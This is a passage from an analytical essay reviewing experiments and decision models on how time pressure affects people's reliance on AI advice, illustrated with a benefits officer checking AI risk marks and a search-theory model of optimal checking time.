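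This calculation assumes that the files on which the AI errs are no harder for the officer than the others. Often they will be harder, since a confusing application can mislead both. Suppose her drift falls to 0.5 on those files. Wrong advice then raises the careful officer's errors on them from 27% to 42%, and the AI has to be right about 71% of the time for a lean of 0.3 to prevent as many errors as it causes. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports a rule of thumb from research on automation that an aid below about 70–75% reliability may be worse than no aid. The similarity between that range and the 71% is a coincidence of the numbers chosen here, but both are well above the 50% at which a mark would carry no information.

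*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a different model, in which the person either takes the advice or rejects it. In that model, a general readiness to accept advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when it is less accurate. In the drift diffusion model, a careful officer who is right 88% of the time can lean slightly towards an AI that is right only 65% of the time and lose nothing, because she keeps reading the evidence. The comparison between her accuracy and the AI's therefore matters most when the choice is between accepting the AI's recommendation outright and ignoring it.

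People also rely too little on advice. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* reports that people take an adviser's reliability into account but often give valuable advice too little weight. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that people often underestimate how reliable automation is, as Skitka's students did.

The results of an experiment in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) were close to the break-even case. Participants who received recommendations took 28.9 seconds per decision on average, while those using a hypothesis-driven design took 48.5 seconds. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the designs. But the recommendations made people more willing to answer "yes" than a control group, and this shift grew between training and testing. Comparing accuracy alone would have missed the shift, which could matter a great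 deal if "yes" meant opening a fraud investigation.

### Anchoring

Many AI outputs are numbers, such as an estimated income or a risk score, and judging them is poorly described as a choice between two answers. In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman proposed a second account, in which people estimate a number by starting from the first value they see and adjusting away from it. They showed that even an irrelevant number pulls later estimates towards it, an effect called anchoring.

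One explanation is that people stop adjusting too early. Suppose an AI puts a claimant's monthly income at £2,000, but the payslips support anything from £1,200 to £1,600. The officer adjusts down from £2,000 and stops at £1,600, the first figure she finds plausible. Had the AI suggested £900, she would have adjusted up and stopped at £1,200. The payslips support both figures, but the £400 difference comes entirely from the AI's suggestion. If she is in a hurry, she may stop before she reaches the plausible range.

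Researchers measure the pull of a number with the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that she moves:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

An officer who first thinks £1,400, sees a recommendation of £2,000 and settles on £1,580 has given the recommendation a weight of 0.3, moving 30% of the way towards it. This is about average, according to research cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). For that study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did, and its influence grew when time was short. Performance improved overall with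 the AI, but in about 7% of cases wrong advice overturned a correct judgment.

Rosbach and colleagues take the influence of the AI's number as evidence of anchoring bias. They also note that moving halfway towards well-intentioned, independent advice is generally rational. A sensible expert would give the two estimates nearly equal weight if the AI were about as accurate as she was, so the weight alone doesn't show a bias. A stricter test would be to give people a number they knew was worthless and check whether it still changed their estimates.

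*Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), which also considers giving people more time as a remedy, defines anchoring by comparing the weight a person gives an AI's prediction with the weight it warrants. Under Bayes' rule, a person multiplies her prior odds by one ratio for the data and another for the AI's prediction. The paper raises the AI's ratio to a power β, which is 1 for a rational person and above 1 for an anchored one. The lean of 0.3 in the worked example multiplies the odds by about 1.8. If the AI is right 55% of the time, its prediction warrants a factor of only 1.2, so β is about 3. If the AI is right 85% of the time, its prediction warrants a factor of 5.7, so the same lean gives a β of about 0.35, and the person gives the prediction far too little weight.

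### Fitting the models to people's choices

The worked example assumes that advice moves the starting point. Researchers can test this by recording what people answer and how long they take, then finding the thresholds, drifts and starting points that best reproduce both.

*Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 46 people each. Participants looked at X-rays, each with a label such as "AI: Fractured", and pressed a key to agree or disagree. In another block, the advice supposedly came from other participants in the first experiment and from trained radiologists in the second. The advice was right on roughly 65% of images in the first experiment and 60% in the second.

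| Share of advice that participants agreed with | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 82% | 26% |
| Second experiment | 84% | 22% |

Van Maanen and colleagues used a model related to the drift diffusion model, in which evidence for each answer adds up separately and the first total to reach its threshold determines the choice. The fits suggested that participants had a prior preference for agreeing with advice. They also set slightly higher thresholds for AI advice than for human advice, and took 90 milliseconds longer over it in the first experiment and 47 in the second. The preference for agreeing was five to 30 times as large as this extra caution about AI. Participants therefore tended to favour advice from either source, if anything slightly less when it came from AI.

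Some of this apparent preference must come from how people processed the image and the advice together, not from a head start. In the first experiment, when AI advice was wrong, the distance to a decision was much shorter for agreeing than for disagreeing (2.84 against 4.57 in the model's units). When the advice was right, the two distances were almost equal (3.90 against 3.83). A head start should be the same in both cases, because people can't know whether the advice is right before they look at the image. The experiments had no condition without advice, so they can't show how many errors the wrong advice caused.

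*Under Pressure*, a master's thesis by van Rossum (2025), comes closer to the worked example. Seventy-four people judged patterns resembling QR codes, with AI advice that was right 60% or 80% of the time. The advice mainly affected the starting point, which leaned further towards agreeing when the advice was more accurate and when people were under time pressure. With enough time, people leaned away from the less accurate AI. The time pressure result needs some care, because model fits often express the starting point as a share of the distance between the thresholds. On that scale, the same lean of 0.3 looks larger when the thresholds come down, even if the person trusts the advice no more than before.

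A study of simulated air traffic control suggests that advice can work by holding back the answer it opposes, rather than by giving the recommended answer a head start. In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues had 24 people each make 2,400 decisions about whether two aircraft would pass too close. For half the decisions, participants had an aid that was right 90% of the time. They answered correctly on 94% of trials when the aid was right and 73% when it was wrong, compared with 89% when they worked alone. Their correct answers took about half a second longer when the aid was wrong. When it was right, they were no faster than without it, whereas a head start should have made them faster.

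Strickland and colleagues found that the advice mostly slowed the build-up of evidence for the opposite answer. They found no support for a version in which the advice gave an initial push. When advice works by slowing the opposite answer, a person cannot decide on the aid's word alone, because she still needs evidence from the screen to reach a threshold. The instructions may have encouraged this caution by warning participants that accepting wrong advice would have much worse consequences for them than rejecting right advice.

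Whether haste magnifies the effect of advice depends on the choice of mechanism. One can roughly represent the air traffic result in the simpler model by letting right advice raise the drift from 1 to 1.5 and wrong advice lower it to 0.5. The careful officer then gets 5% of files wrong with right advice and 27% with wrong advice, a gap of 22 points. The hurried officer gets 18% and 38% wrong, a gap of 20 points, so she makes more errors overall but the quality of the advice affects her slightly less. When advice shifted the starting point instead, the gap grew from 18 points for the careful officer to 54 for the hurried one.

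Evidence from other tasks supports both mechanisms:

- In *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes of experts*, pathologists and novices looked for a type of immature blood cell. A cue that one was likely slightly shifted their starting points before they saw the image.
- *Oscillatory signatures of monitoring and anticipatory strategies for probabilistic vs deterministic cues* reports that the starting points of 54 people moved further as the cue became more reliable, as Bayes' rule would recommend.
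- In *Prior information use and response caution in perceptual decision-making*, the most plausible model had cues changing both the starting point and the drift.
- *A race to belief* (2025) studied a different choice, between an AI and a human as a source of information. People's starting points were close to neutral, and their preferences appeared in the drift, towards the AI for questions of knowledge and towards humans for social ones.

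How people use a decision aid's advice may depend on how much they trust it. *Automated decision aids* (2023) compared aids that were 75% and 95% reliable in the same kind of air traffic task. People treated the less reliable aid mainly as an adviser, but counted the more reliable aid's advice directly as evidence for the answer it recommended. People who did this more also reported more trust in the aid. When a system is good and officers know it, its recommendation could therefore supply most of the evidence a hurried officer needs to reach a decision.

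### Seeking evidence and skipping it

In the drift diffusion model, evidence arrives steadily for as long as a person waits. This describes reading an X-ray on a screen better than reviewing a benefits file. The model will overstate how much accuracy an experienced officer loses by deciding quickly if she knows which page to open first. An officer can also get new evidence by ordering a bank statement or phoning an employer. An "investigate" mark might affect which of these she does, and a model with a single drift rate cannot represent that choice.

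People gather less evidence when they have an aid. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, participants had to identify a hostile ship and could watch for as many steps as they liked. They stopped after an average of 15.85 steps with the aid and 20.01 without it, and were more accurate with it. Participants who watched for longer also tended to be more accurate, with or without the aid, so some of those who stopped early with the aid may have lost part of its benefit.

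An officer can also skip the evidence altogether. Participants in the X-ray and air traffic experiments had the evidence on the same screen as the advice, so looking at it took almost no effort. In a benefits office, the mark may be on the first screen and the bank statements several clicks away. The officer then has to decide whether to open the statements when she knows only the mark, the system's reputation and how long statements usually take to read.

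## Experiments on people using AI advice under time limits

If a recommendation makes people lean towards its answer from the start, a tighter time limit should make them accept more wrong advice. If it mostly slows the build-up of evidence for the opposite answer, the limit should matter much less. Researchers have tested this by giving people AI advice and varying how long they had to decide. Because the researchers set the limits, these experiments test time pressure rather than a preference for speed, although a few also recorded something close to that preference. Hurried people accepted more wrong advice in some experiments but not in others.

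### Advice on the screen from the start

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked online participants to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own rules linking symptoms to medicines, so participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Two medicines were correct, but one treated more symptoms and earned full marks, while the other earned half. The researchers programmed the AI to recommend the best medicine about 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%, giving it an average score of 0.70. Each recommendation included a short reason that participants could check against the rules.

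Participants under time pressure saw two clocks. One counted down the session, and the other showed a recommended 60 seconds for each alien, turning orange and then red as the time ran out. This put pressure on people to hurry, but they could go over the 60 seconds.

Experiment 1 had 159 people work four five-minute shifts each, alternating between shifts with and without the clocks. Those who saw the advice first accepted 51% of the wrong or second-best recommendations without the clocks and 56% with them. This difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.13). If the clocks had no effect, a gap at least this large would still occur about 13% of the time.

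Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people who began without the clocks sped up once they had worked a shift with them and stayed fast after the clocks were removed, which complicated the comparison. In experiment 2, therefore, 316 people each worked a single 20-minute session, either with the clocks throughout or without them. Overreliance on advice shown first was 41% without the clocks and 59% with them (p = 0.008). People averaged 76 seconds per alien without the clocks and 41 seconds with them.

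The results of the two experiments are more similar than their p-values suggest. Hurried people accepted about the same share of bad advice in both, 56% and 59%. The difference comes from the people without clocks, who took only 48 seconds per alien in experiment 1, where they had clocks in other shifts, and 76 seconds in experiment 2, where they never saw one. The face-matching study mentioned earlier, *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, is further evidence that people rely more on automated advice when they are hurried.

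Because hurried habits persist, lifting a deadline may not show why an officer skims. An officer who has spent years closing a file every ten minutes may keep that pace when her caseload shrinks because she has learned to work that way. Her manager could easily mistake the habit for a preference. New recruits who never worked under the old caseload would make a better comparison.

Some people also accepted more bad advice than others, regardless of the clocks. Those who overrelied on the AI in the first half of experiment 2 tended to do so in the second half. Swaroop and colleagues report that these people also answered faster, even without the clocks, when they could choose their own speed. This comes close to showing a link between speed preference and overreliance, but the strength of the link is unclear. The paper describes the correlations as highly significant, but the printed values,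 −0.04 and −0.02, are far too small to be significant in a sample of this size. It is also uncertain which causes which, because accepting a recommendation is itself a way to finish sooner.

### Advice on request

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, let participants choose whether to ask a chatbot for advice while answering seven problems that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five. The chatbot ran GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on about half of the problems and the tempting wrong one on the rest, each with a short explanation.

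Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using one's own intuition and reasoning. They distinguish this from using a calculator, where the person hands over one step but still directs the reasoning. In Study 1, which had no time limit, 238 of the 359 participants could use a chatbot. They consulted it on just over half of the problems, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

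The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people reach the same wrong answers by themselves. Participants without a chatbot got 45.8% of the problems right. Those who had one got 31.5% right when its answer was wrong, a drop of about 14 percentage points, but they consulted it on only 52.8% of these problems. If they did as well as the unaided group when they didn't consult it, their accuracy must have dropped by about 27 points when they did, which is still a large effect.

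It is harder to say whether this amounts to surrender, because someone who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing would produce the same data as someone who copied the answer without reading. Shaw and Nave also accept that deferring to a system that usually does better can be sensible.

In Study 1, people with a high need for closure did not consult the chatbot more often than others, but they were more likely to adopt its answer once they had consulted it (odds ratio 2.11 per standard deviation, p = 0.036). For someone who would otherwise adopt 80% of the answers, a one standard deviation increase in need for closure would raise that to about 89%. The result fits Kruglanski and Webster's account of people seizing on the first firm answer. However, it is fragile because the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.05 to 4.25, the test was one of about a dozen on personal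 traits, and Shaw and Nave did not use the questionnaire again in their later studies. It also combines right and wrong answers, so it does not show that these people were worse at telling them apart. Trust in AI was a stronger predictor of following wrong answers, with an odds ratio of 3.47.

Study 2 added a time limit of 30 seconds per problem for 228 of its 485 participants. Everyone answered one problem without the chatbot, and accuracy on it was 32.6% among participants with the time limit and 46.9% among the rest.

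| When people consulted the chatbot | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Followed its wrong answers | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Followed its right answers | 80.3% | 67.4% |

The time limit clearly made the problems harder. Under it, people followed the AI's right answers less often but did not follow its wrong answers more often, which is unexpected if they were surrendering their judgment to the AI. Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the limit affected the two rates differently (p = 0.102).

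Timeouts may have distorted these figures. Shaw and Nave counted running out of time as a wrong answer. If they also counted it as not following the chatbot, timeouts would have lowered the rates at which people followed both right and wrong advice under the limit. If timeouts explain the whole drop when the chatbot was right, about 16% of those consultations ended without an answer. If the same share timed out when the chatbot was wrong, the people who answered in time followed it about 86% of the time, compared with 75% without a limit. Study 2 found no increase in overreliance, but timeouts could have masked one.

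### Advice after a first answer

Swaroop and colleagues also tested giving people the AI's advice after they had made an initial decision, with a recommended 20 seconds to reconsider. Timers raised overreliance from 37% to 42% in experiment 1 and from 36% to 44% in experiment 2. Both increases were less than half the 18-point rise in experiment 2 when the advice came first.

In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separately varied how long people could look at a problem before giving a first answer and how long they then had to weigh the AI's suggestion. A single deadline for the whole decision combines these two limits. The problems involved spatial reasoning and estimating how many objects were present. People followed the AI more often when they had longer to weigh its suggestion, while the effect of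 the time for the initial look depended on the task. Participants generally stuck to their first answers, so a short limit at the end left them less opportunity to change their minds, whether the AI was right or wrong.

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) found a different pattern. In the study, 302 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People are right about 55% of the time on this task, barely better than guessing. Each participant gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. A correct final answer earned 50 cents, but in the timed part only if the participant finished within 30 seconds. The AI was right on half of the reviews they saw.

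Haduong and Smith measured how often people whose first answer was wrong switched to the AI's correct answer, and how often people whose first answer was correct kept it despite wrong advice. Some participants also saw an explanation of the AI's answer.

| Explanation shown | Number of people | Effect of the time limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | Little change in the use of right advice; less resistance to wrong advice |
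| Highlighted words | 102 | Less use of right advice; less resistance to wrong advice |
| Text written by ChatGPT | 101 | Both fell significantly (p < 0.01 for each) |

Haduong and Smith conclude that stress led people to rely more on the AI. Greater reliance explains why they gave in to wrong advice, but it should also have led them to correct more of their own mistakes, and when given explanations they corrected fewer. Hurried people seem instead to have become worse at judging which advice to take. The measures are noisy, however, because each person judged only eight reviews under the time limit. At 55% accuracy, that leaves only about two chances to accept right advice and two to resist wrong advice.

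The participants also hurried more than they had to. With a 30-second limit, they spent about 20 seconds on each review, compared with about 30 seconds when there was no limit. The deadline may have increased their wish to finish, or they may have left a margin to be sure of the bonus. When a wrong answer cost 80 cents, people took 40% longer to give their first answer and 10% longer to consider the advice, with little change in accuracy.

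### Pathologists and military officers

Most of these participants were members of the public doing an unfamiliar task. In a pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 experts did familiar work, estimating percentages of tumour cells in images. For half of the images, they had a ten-second countdown.

The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level required for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI advice, an expert who had been right alone changed to a wrong answer after following the AI's advice. In another 29, correct advice led an expert to fix a mistake. Of the 38 harmful changes, 19 were among the 280 estimates made under the countdown and 19 were among the 280 made without it, or about 7% of each group.

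With such small numbers, the margin of error on the difference is about four percentage points either way, so the countdown could have raised the rate from 7% to about 11% without the experiment detecting it. The 7% is not comparable with the overreliance rates in the alien experiments, because it is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right. Some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. The experts made their unaided estimates two weeks earlier, and someone who estimates 27% for a borderline image could easily estimate 23% two weeks later.

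When wrong advice did overturn a sound judgment, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under the countdown and 19.4 without it. In an earlier report on the same experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) take this as a sign that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But each average is based on 19 widely scattered cases, and the difference of 8.4 points has a standard error of about six, so it could well be due to chance.

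The full set of estimates gives better evidence. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the weight on the AI's number rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it, while the weight on the expert's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. A separate measure of how far experts moved towards the AI also rose, from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017). Asking experts how sure they felt would not have revealed the shift, because their confidence hardly changed. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), another paper on the experiment, reports average confidence of 3.65 without the countdown and 3.63 with it, on a five-point scale.

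In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels played drone operators who had to decide within either 15 or 4 seconds whether to attack. In some blocks of trials, they received AI advice after reviewing the details of the scenario. They attacked in 95.8% of the scenarios where an attack was clearly justified and 1.8% of those where it was clearly wrong. They attacked in 60.3% of the moral dilemmas, where an attack risked harming civilians but holding back could endanger allied troops.

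Salatino and colleagues report that neither the time limit nor the AI affected these percentages. However, the share of attacks is a poor measure of reliance, because the effects of advice to attack and advice to hold back could cancel out. Participants felt slightly less responsible for their decisions with AI advice than without it (69.1 against 75.2, on a scale from −100 to 100). They also felt less responsible with a limit of four seconds than with one of 15 (70.8 against 73.3).

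A follow-up, *Split-Second Decisions*, avoids the problem of cancelling by including AI suggestions that were obviously wrong. Having the AI made cadets and officers more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations, but the tighter time limit did not increase this effect. This is the clearest negative result for the idea that hurry causes overreliance. However, the faults in this advice were easy to see, while a wrong mark in a benefits file usually looks as plausible as a right one.

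Other experiments with operators have had mixed results. Salatino and colleagues describe an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft (2024) in which people assigning unmanned vehicles to missions caught fewer of the automated system's errors when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25. Rieger and Manzey (2020) had people inspect X-rays of luggage for 4.5 or 9 seconds, with a reliable aid, an unreliable one or none. Salatino and colleagues emphasise that participants in that study agreed with many wrong recommendations, while Rosbach and colleagues cite it as evidence that people rely on a system less when time is short. Both descriptions could be true, since people can accept many wrong recommendations and still accept fewer than they would with more time.

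### Why the results differ

The results may differ partly because people had to ask for the advice in some experiments but not in others. Someone who opens a chatbot has often already decided to rely on it. Shaw and Nave's participants followed three-quarters of its wrong answers even without a time limit, which left less room for time pressure to raise that share. In the alien task, the advice appeared automatically, and without time limits people accepted only 41% of the bad recommendations. But automatic display cannot be the whole explanation, because the pathologists and the drone operators also received advice automatically, and time pressure did not make them accept wrong advice more often.

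Using advice also takes time. The alien recommendation was a line or two in a red box, next to the rules that participants were already reading. To use the chatbot, people had to open it, ask a question and read the reply, all within 30 seconds. Someone in a hurry may find it quicker to trust their own first guess. Shaw and Nave's participants consulted the chatbot slightly less under the time limit, on 49.9% of problems compared with 53.9%. Hurry could therefore make a benefits officer accept a risk score at the top of a file, which is quick to read like the red box, but ignore a five-page AI summary of the same file, which takes longer to use, like the chatbot.

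The point at which time runs short also seems to matter. People tend to keep the answer they already have, which is often the AI's if the advice came first and their own if it came second. This would explain why the clocks increased overreliance most when the alien advice came first, and why Cao and colleagues found that people followed advice less when they had little time to reconsider. This tendency also resembles the freezing that Kruglanski and Webster describe. Haduong and Smith's results fit less well, because hurried people gave up more of their correct first answers even though the advice came second. But their participants were close to guessing, so they may have had little attachment to those answers.

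Expertise may protect people to some extent. In the pathology experiment, experts with longer careers relied less on the AI. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its estimate, reliance was about 0.18 lower among those with over 15 years' experience than among those with under five. But these experts may also have felt less pressure. Pathologists normally estimate tumour cells at a glance, and the ten-second countdown increased their average unaided error only from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. In the alien experiment, time limits cut the average score of people working alone from 0.66 to 0.51. None of these experiments gave the same timed task to experts and novices, so the effect of expertise can't be separated from the effect of the task.

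The severity of the time limit alone does not explain why the results disagree. Time pressure reduced unaided accuracy about as much in Shaw and Nave's experiment as in the alien task, but overreliance rose clearly only in the alien task. The drone operators had barely a quarter of their usual time, yet they did not follow wrong advice more often.

The timing explanation has the best support because Cao and colleagues varied the two limits within one experiment. The evidence for the other explanations comes mostly from comparing experiments that differ in many ways. If all the explanations are partly right, time pressure most affects officers who see a short, plausible recommendation before forming their own view. Many claims-handling systems probably put officers in that position.

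### Accepting more advice without doing much worse

People can accept wrong advice more often and still make few additional mistakes overall, because they may also accept correct advice more often. The table compares performance in the experiments that also tested people without AI. Each cell gives the result without the time limit, then with it.

| Experiment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
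| Aliens, experiment 1 (average score, advice first) | 0.58 → 0.59 | 0.74 → 0.72 |
| Aliens, experiment 2 (average score, advice first) | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.77 → 0.74 |
| Chatbot, Study 2 (share correct) | 46.9% → 32.6% | 51.9% → 38.9% |
| Pathology (average error, lower is better) | 13.6 → 15.3 points | 11.7 → 12.2 points |

The clearest case is experiment 2 of the alien task, where time limits raised overreliance by 18 percentage points but lowered the average score by only 0.03 with AI, compared with 0.15 without it. Bad advice appeared on about 40% of the puzzles, so the extra overreliance affected about seven puzzles in 100, and people would have got some of those wrong anyway.

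These participants even had good reason to rely more on the AI when they were in a hurry. With plenty of time, people working alone scored 0.66, nearly as much as the AI's 0.70. Under time limits they scored only 0.51, while the AI did as well as before. A person who noticed this would give the AI's advice more weight, and the strategy grading described at the start would count that as correct, even though her overreliance rate would rise. Hurried participants who saw the advice first still scored 0.74, so on average they were doing more than copying the AI. But when Swaroop and colleagues split people by how much they overrelied, only the less reliant half reliably beat the AI's own score.

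People could also treat far more aliens with the clocks. At the average times in experiment 2, someone given advice first would finish about 16 puzzles in 20 minutes without the clocks and 29 with them. The total score would rise from about 12 to 22, and the marks lost from about four to eight. An agency with a long waiting list might welcome this exchange, but each claimant would get a quicker decision with a slightly greater risk of it being wrong.

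Time pressure can sometimes improve results. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes earlier research by Rice and Keller (2009) on a highly reliable aid. With enough time, operators relied on the aid too little. They tended to ignore its recommendations and did worse than it would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed its recommendations and performed as well as the aid or better.

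Shaw and Nave likewise argue that a correct AI answer reduces the effect of time pressure, but their results support this only in part. When the chatbot was set to give the right answer, people were more accurate than those without a chatbot, but the time limit reduced accuracy by 13.5 percentage points in both groups. The limit had a smaller effect on people who consulted the chatbot at least twice. With right answers available, their accuracy fell from 80.0% to 71.3%, compared with a fall from 51.5% to 34.0% among people who hardly used it. People chose whether to use the chatbot, so other differences between the groups could explain some of this. When the chatbot was wrong, those who consulted it at least twice got only 20.4% of the problems right without the limit and 12.1% with it.

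Whether accepting more advice does harm depends largely on how often the AI is wrong, and the systems in these experiments were wrong very often. Swaroop and colleagues programmed their system's errors, and Shaw and Nave instructed GPT-4o to make errors. Haduong and Smith used a simple text classifier that was right 86% of the time in testing, but they chose reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. ChatGPT wrote some of the explanations but did not choose the answers. Rosbach and colleagues used an image-recognition model that was highly accurate on only about half of the study images.

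Current models err less often than GPT-4o did, and much less often than a chatbot instructed to be wrong half the time. If people accept 80% of wrong answers, a system that is wrong in half of all cases leads to 40 accepted errors per 100 decisions, while one that is wrong in 2% of cases leads to fewer than two. But the 80% figure comes from an experiment in which errors were common. The rate may be higher when errors are rare, because an officer who has checked 49 marks and found them all correct has less reason to check the fiftieth.

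## When people check an AI's answer and when they skip it

On most files, the bank statements confirm the AI's recommendation, so a benefits officer may be tempted to leave them unopened. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that skipping such checks is closer to a choice than to a bias that applies whatever the circumstances, which is how researchers often treat it. They say people weigh the effort of checking against the value of being right, though not necessarily consciously. If so, the same person should check more when checking gets easier or mistakes become more serious.

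### Finding the way out of a maze

Vasconcelos and colleagues studied when people check an AI's answer in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested one, which was right about 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line carefully could spot the mistake.

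| What the researchers changed | Share of wrong suggestions that people accepted |
|---|---|
| Larger mazes (25 × 25 squares instead of 10 × 10), no route shown | Rose |
| AI's route drawn on the maze | Fell in the largest mazes (50 × 50), no clear change in the others |
| Route written in words ("left, up, right") instead of drawn | Rose |
| Drawn route turned blue after crossing a wall | Fell to 0%, among 15 people |
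| Bonus of $0.50 for each right answer instead of $0.01 | Fell |

In a small maze, people can find the exit about as easily as they can follow the AI's route, so the route saves them little effort. In the largest mazes, it saves a lot of searching. A written route worked no better than no route, presumably because matching the words to the maze was as tedious as solving it. In the last experiment, people could give up part of their pay to see the AI's route. They gave up more when the maze was harder and when the route was drawn rather than written.

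The effect of the bonus is the best evidence that people were choosing whether to check the AI's answer, since the same participants solved equally large mazes for both bonuses and only the pay changed. The effect of maze size is weaker evidence. Larger mazes could also raise overreliance because people who try to check the answer get lost. Making the answer easier to check seems to have mattered more than paying more. On the scale of the statistical model, drawing the route for participants reduced overreliance by 2.47, and multiplying the bonus by 50 reduced it by 0.93. The drawn route was an unusually good aid, because it always exposed the AI's mistakes, which few real explanations do.

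In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify what a chatbot tells them, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. Many of the selective checkers based the decision on the stakes or on whether an answer seemed odd. In a survey reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% of people said that high-stakes subjects prompt them to double-check.

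People who check an AI's answers may not check the ones that are wrong. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that when a chatbot showed no sign of uncertainty, there was no significant difference in how often people checked its wrong and right answers. When the chatbot showed how uncertain it was about each answer as a whole, 51% reported searching the internet when the answer was wrong and 40% when it was right.

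### How long a check is worth

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) offers a simple model of how long a sensible person would spend checking an AI's answer. The model builds on search theory, which the mathematician B. O. Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s to describe how long it takes to find a hidden target.

Suppose the AI is wrong on a share q of files. If a file contains an error, the officer has the same chance of finding it in each minute she looks, and finding it takes her κ minutes on average. The chance that she finds it within V minutes is then

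$$1-e^{-V/\kappa}$$

An error she finds costs R minutes to put right. An error she misses costs c minutes, which includes the time of everyone who later has to deal with it, such as the claimant and the appeals staff. The average cost of a file, in minutes, is therefore

$$V + q\left[R\left(1-e^{-V/\kappa}\right) + c\,e^{-V/\kappa}\right]$$

One more minute of checking saves about q(c − R)e^(−V/κ)/κ minutes of later trouble. This saving shrinks as she goes on, because she has probably found any error already. She should stop when a further minute saves only a minute, which happens at

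$$V^{*}=\kappa\ln\!\left(\frac{q}{q^{\dagger}}\right),\qquad q^{\dagger}=\frac{\kappa}{c-R}$$

If the AI's error rate is below q†, even the first minute of checking costs more than it saves.

In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it means losing 600. This makes q† about 0.85%. The table shows what happens at several error rates, for an officer who knows the true rate and for one who believes it is a tenth of that.

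| AI's true error rate | Knows the rate: checking time | Knows the rate: files with a missed error | Believes a tenth of it: checking time | Believes a tenth of it: files with a missed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 min | 0.85% | 6.3 min | 8.5% |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 0.85% | 0.8 min | 8.5% |
| 3% | 6.3 min | 0.85% | none | 3% |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 0.85% | none | 1% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% | none | 0.5% |

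The officer who knows the AI's error rate checks each file until the chance of an undetected error has fallen to 0.85%. She therefore misses an error on the same share of files whether the AI is wrong on 30% of them or 1%, though she finishes sooner with the more accurate system. An agency that bought a more accurate system and then audited its decisions might find as many errors as before, although its officers would be working faster. But if checking became easier, with κ falling from five minutes to two and a half, an officer facing a 10% error rate would miss half as many errors and check for 7.9 minutes instead of 12.3.

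In this model, trusting the AI too much wastes more time than trusting it too little. If the true error rate is 10% and the officer knows it, each file takes up 18 minutes of everyone's time on average, including time lost later to errors she missed. If she believes the rate is 1%, the total rises to 52 minutes, though her own timesheet would show a saving because she spends about 12 minutes less on each file. An officer who overestimates the error rate tenfold wastes about seven minutes a file.

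### Other people's costs and the officer's impatience

The model assumes that the officer cares about all 600 minutes. Most of that cost falls on other people, above all on the claimant, who may spend weeks without money while an appeal goes through. Suppose she feels only 60 minutes of it. Her own break-even error rate is then

$$\frac{\kappa}{60-R}=\frac{5}{50}=10\%$$

If the AI is wrong on 10% of files, any checking would take the official more time than it saves her. Skipping the check leaves her with an average of six minutes of later trouble per file, while the full 12-minute check would bring her total to about 14 minutes. For everyone else, though, the average is 60 minutes for an unchecked file and 18 for a properly checked one. If a missed error made only ten minutes of work for her, she would never check, however bad the system was, because an error she found would make just as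 much work. How much of the trouble from missed errors falls on an official depends on things like caseloads and who takes the blame.

A speed preference enters the model through the price of her time. If each minute of checking feels to her like w minutes, she stops when a further minute saves w minutes of later trouble. This gives

$$V=\kappa\ln\!\left(\frac{q}{w\,q^{\dagger}}\right)$$

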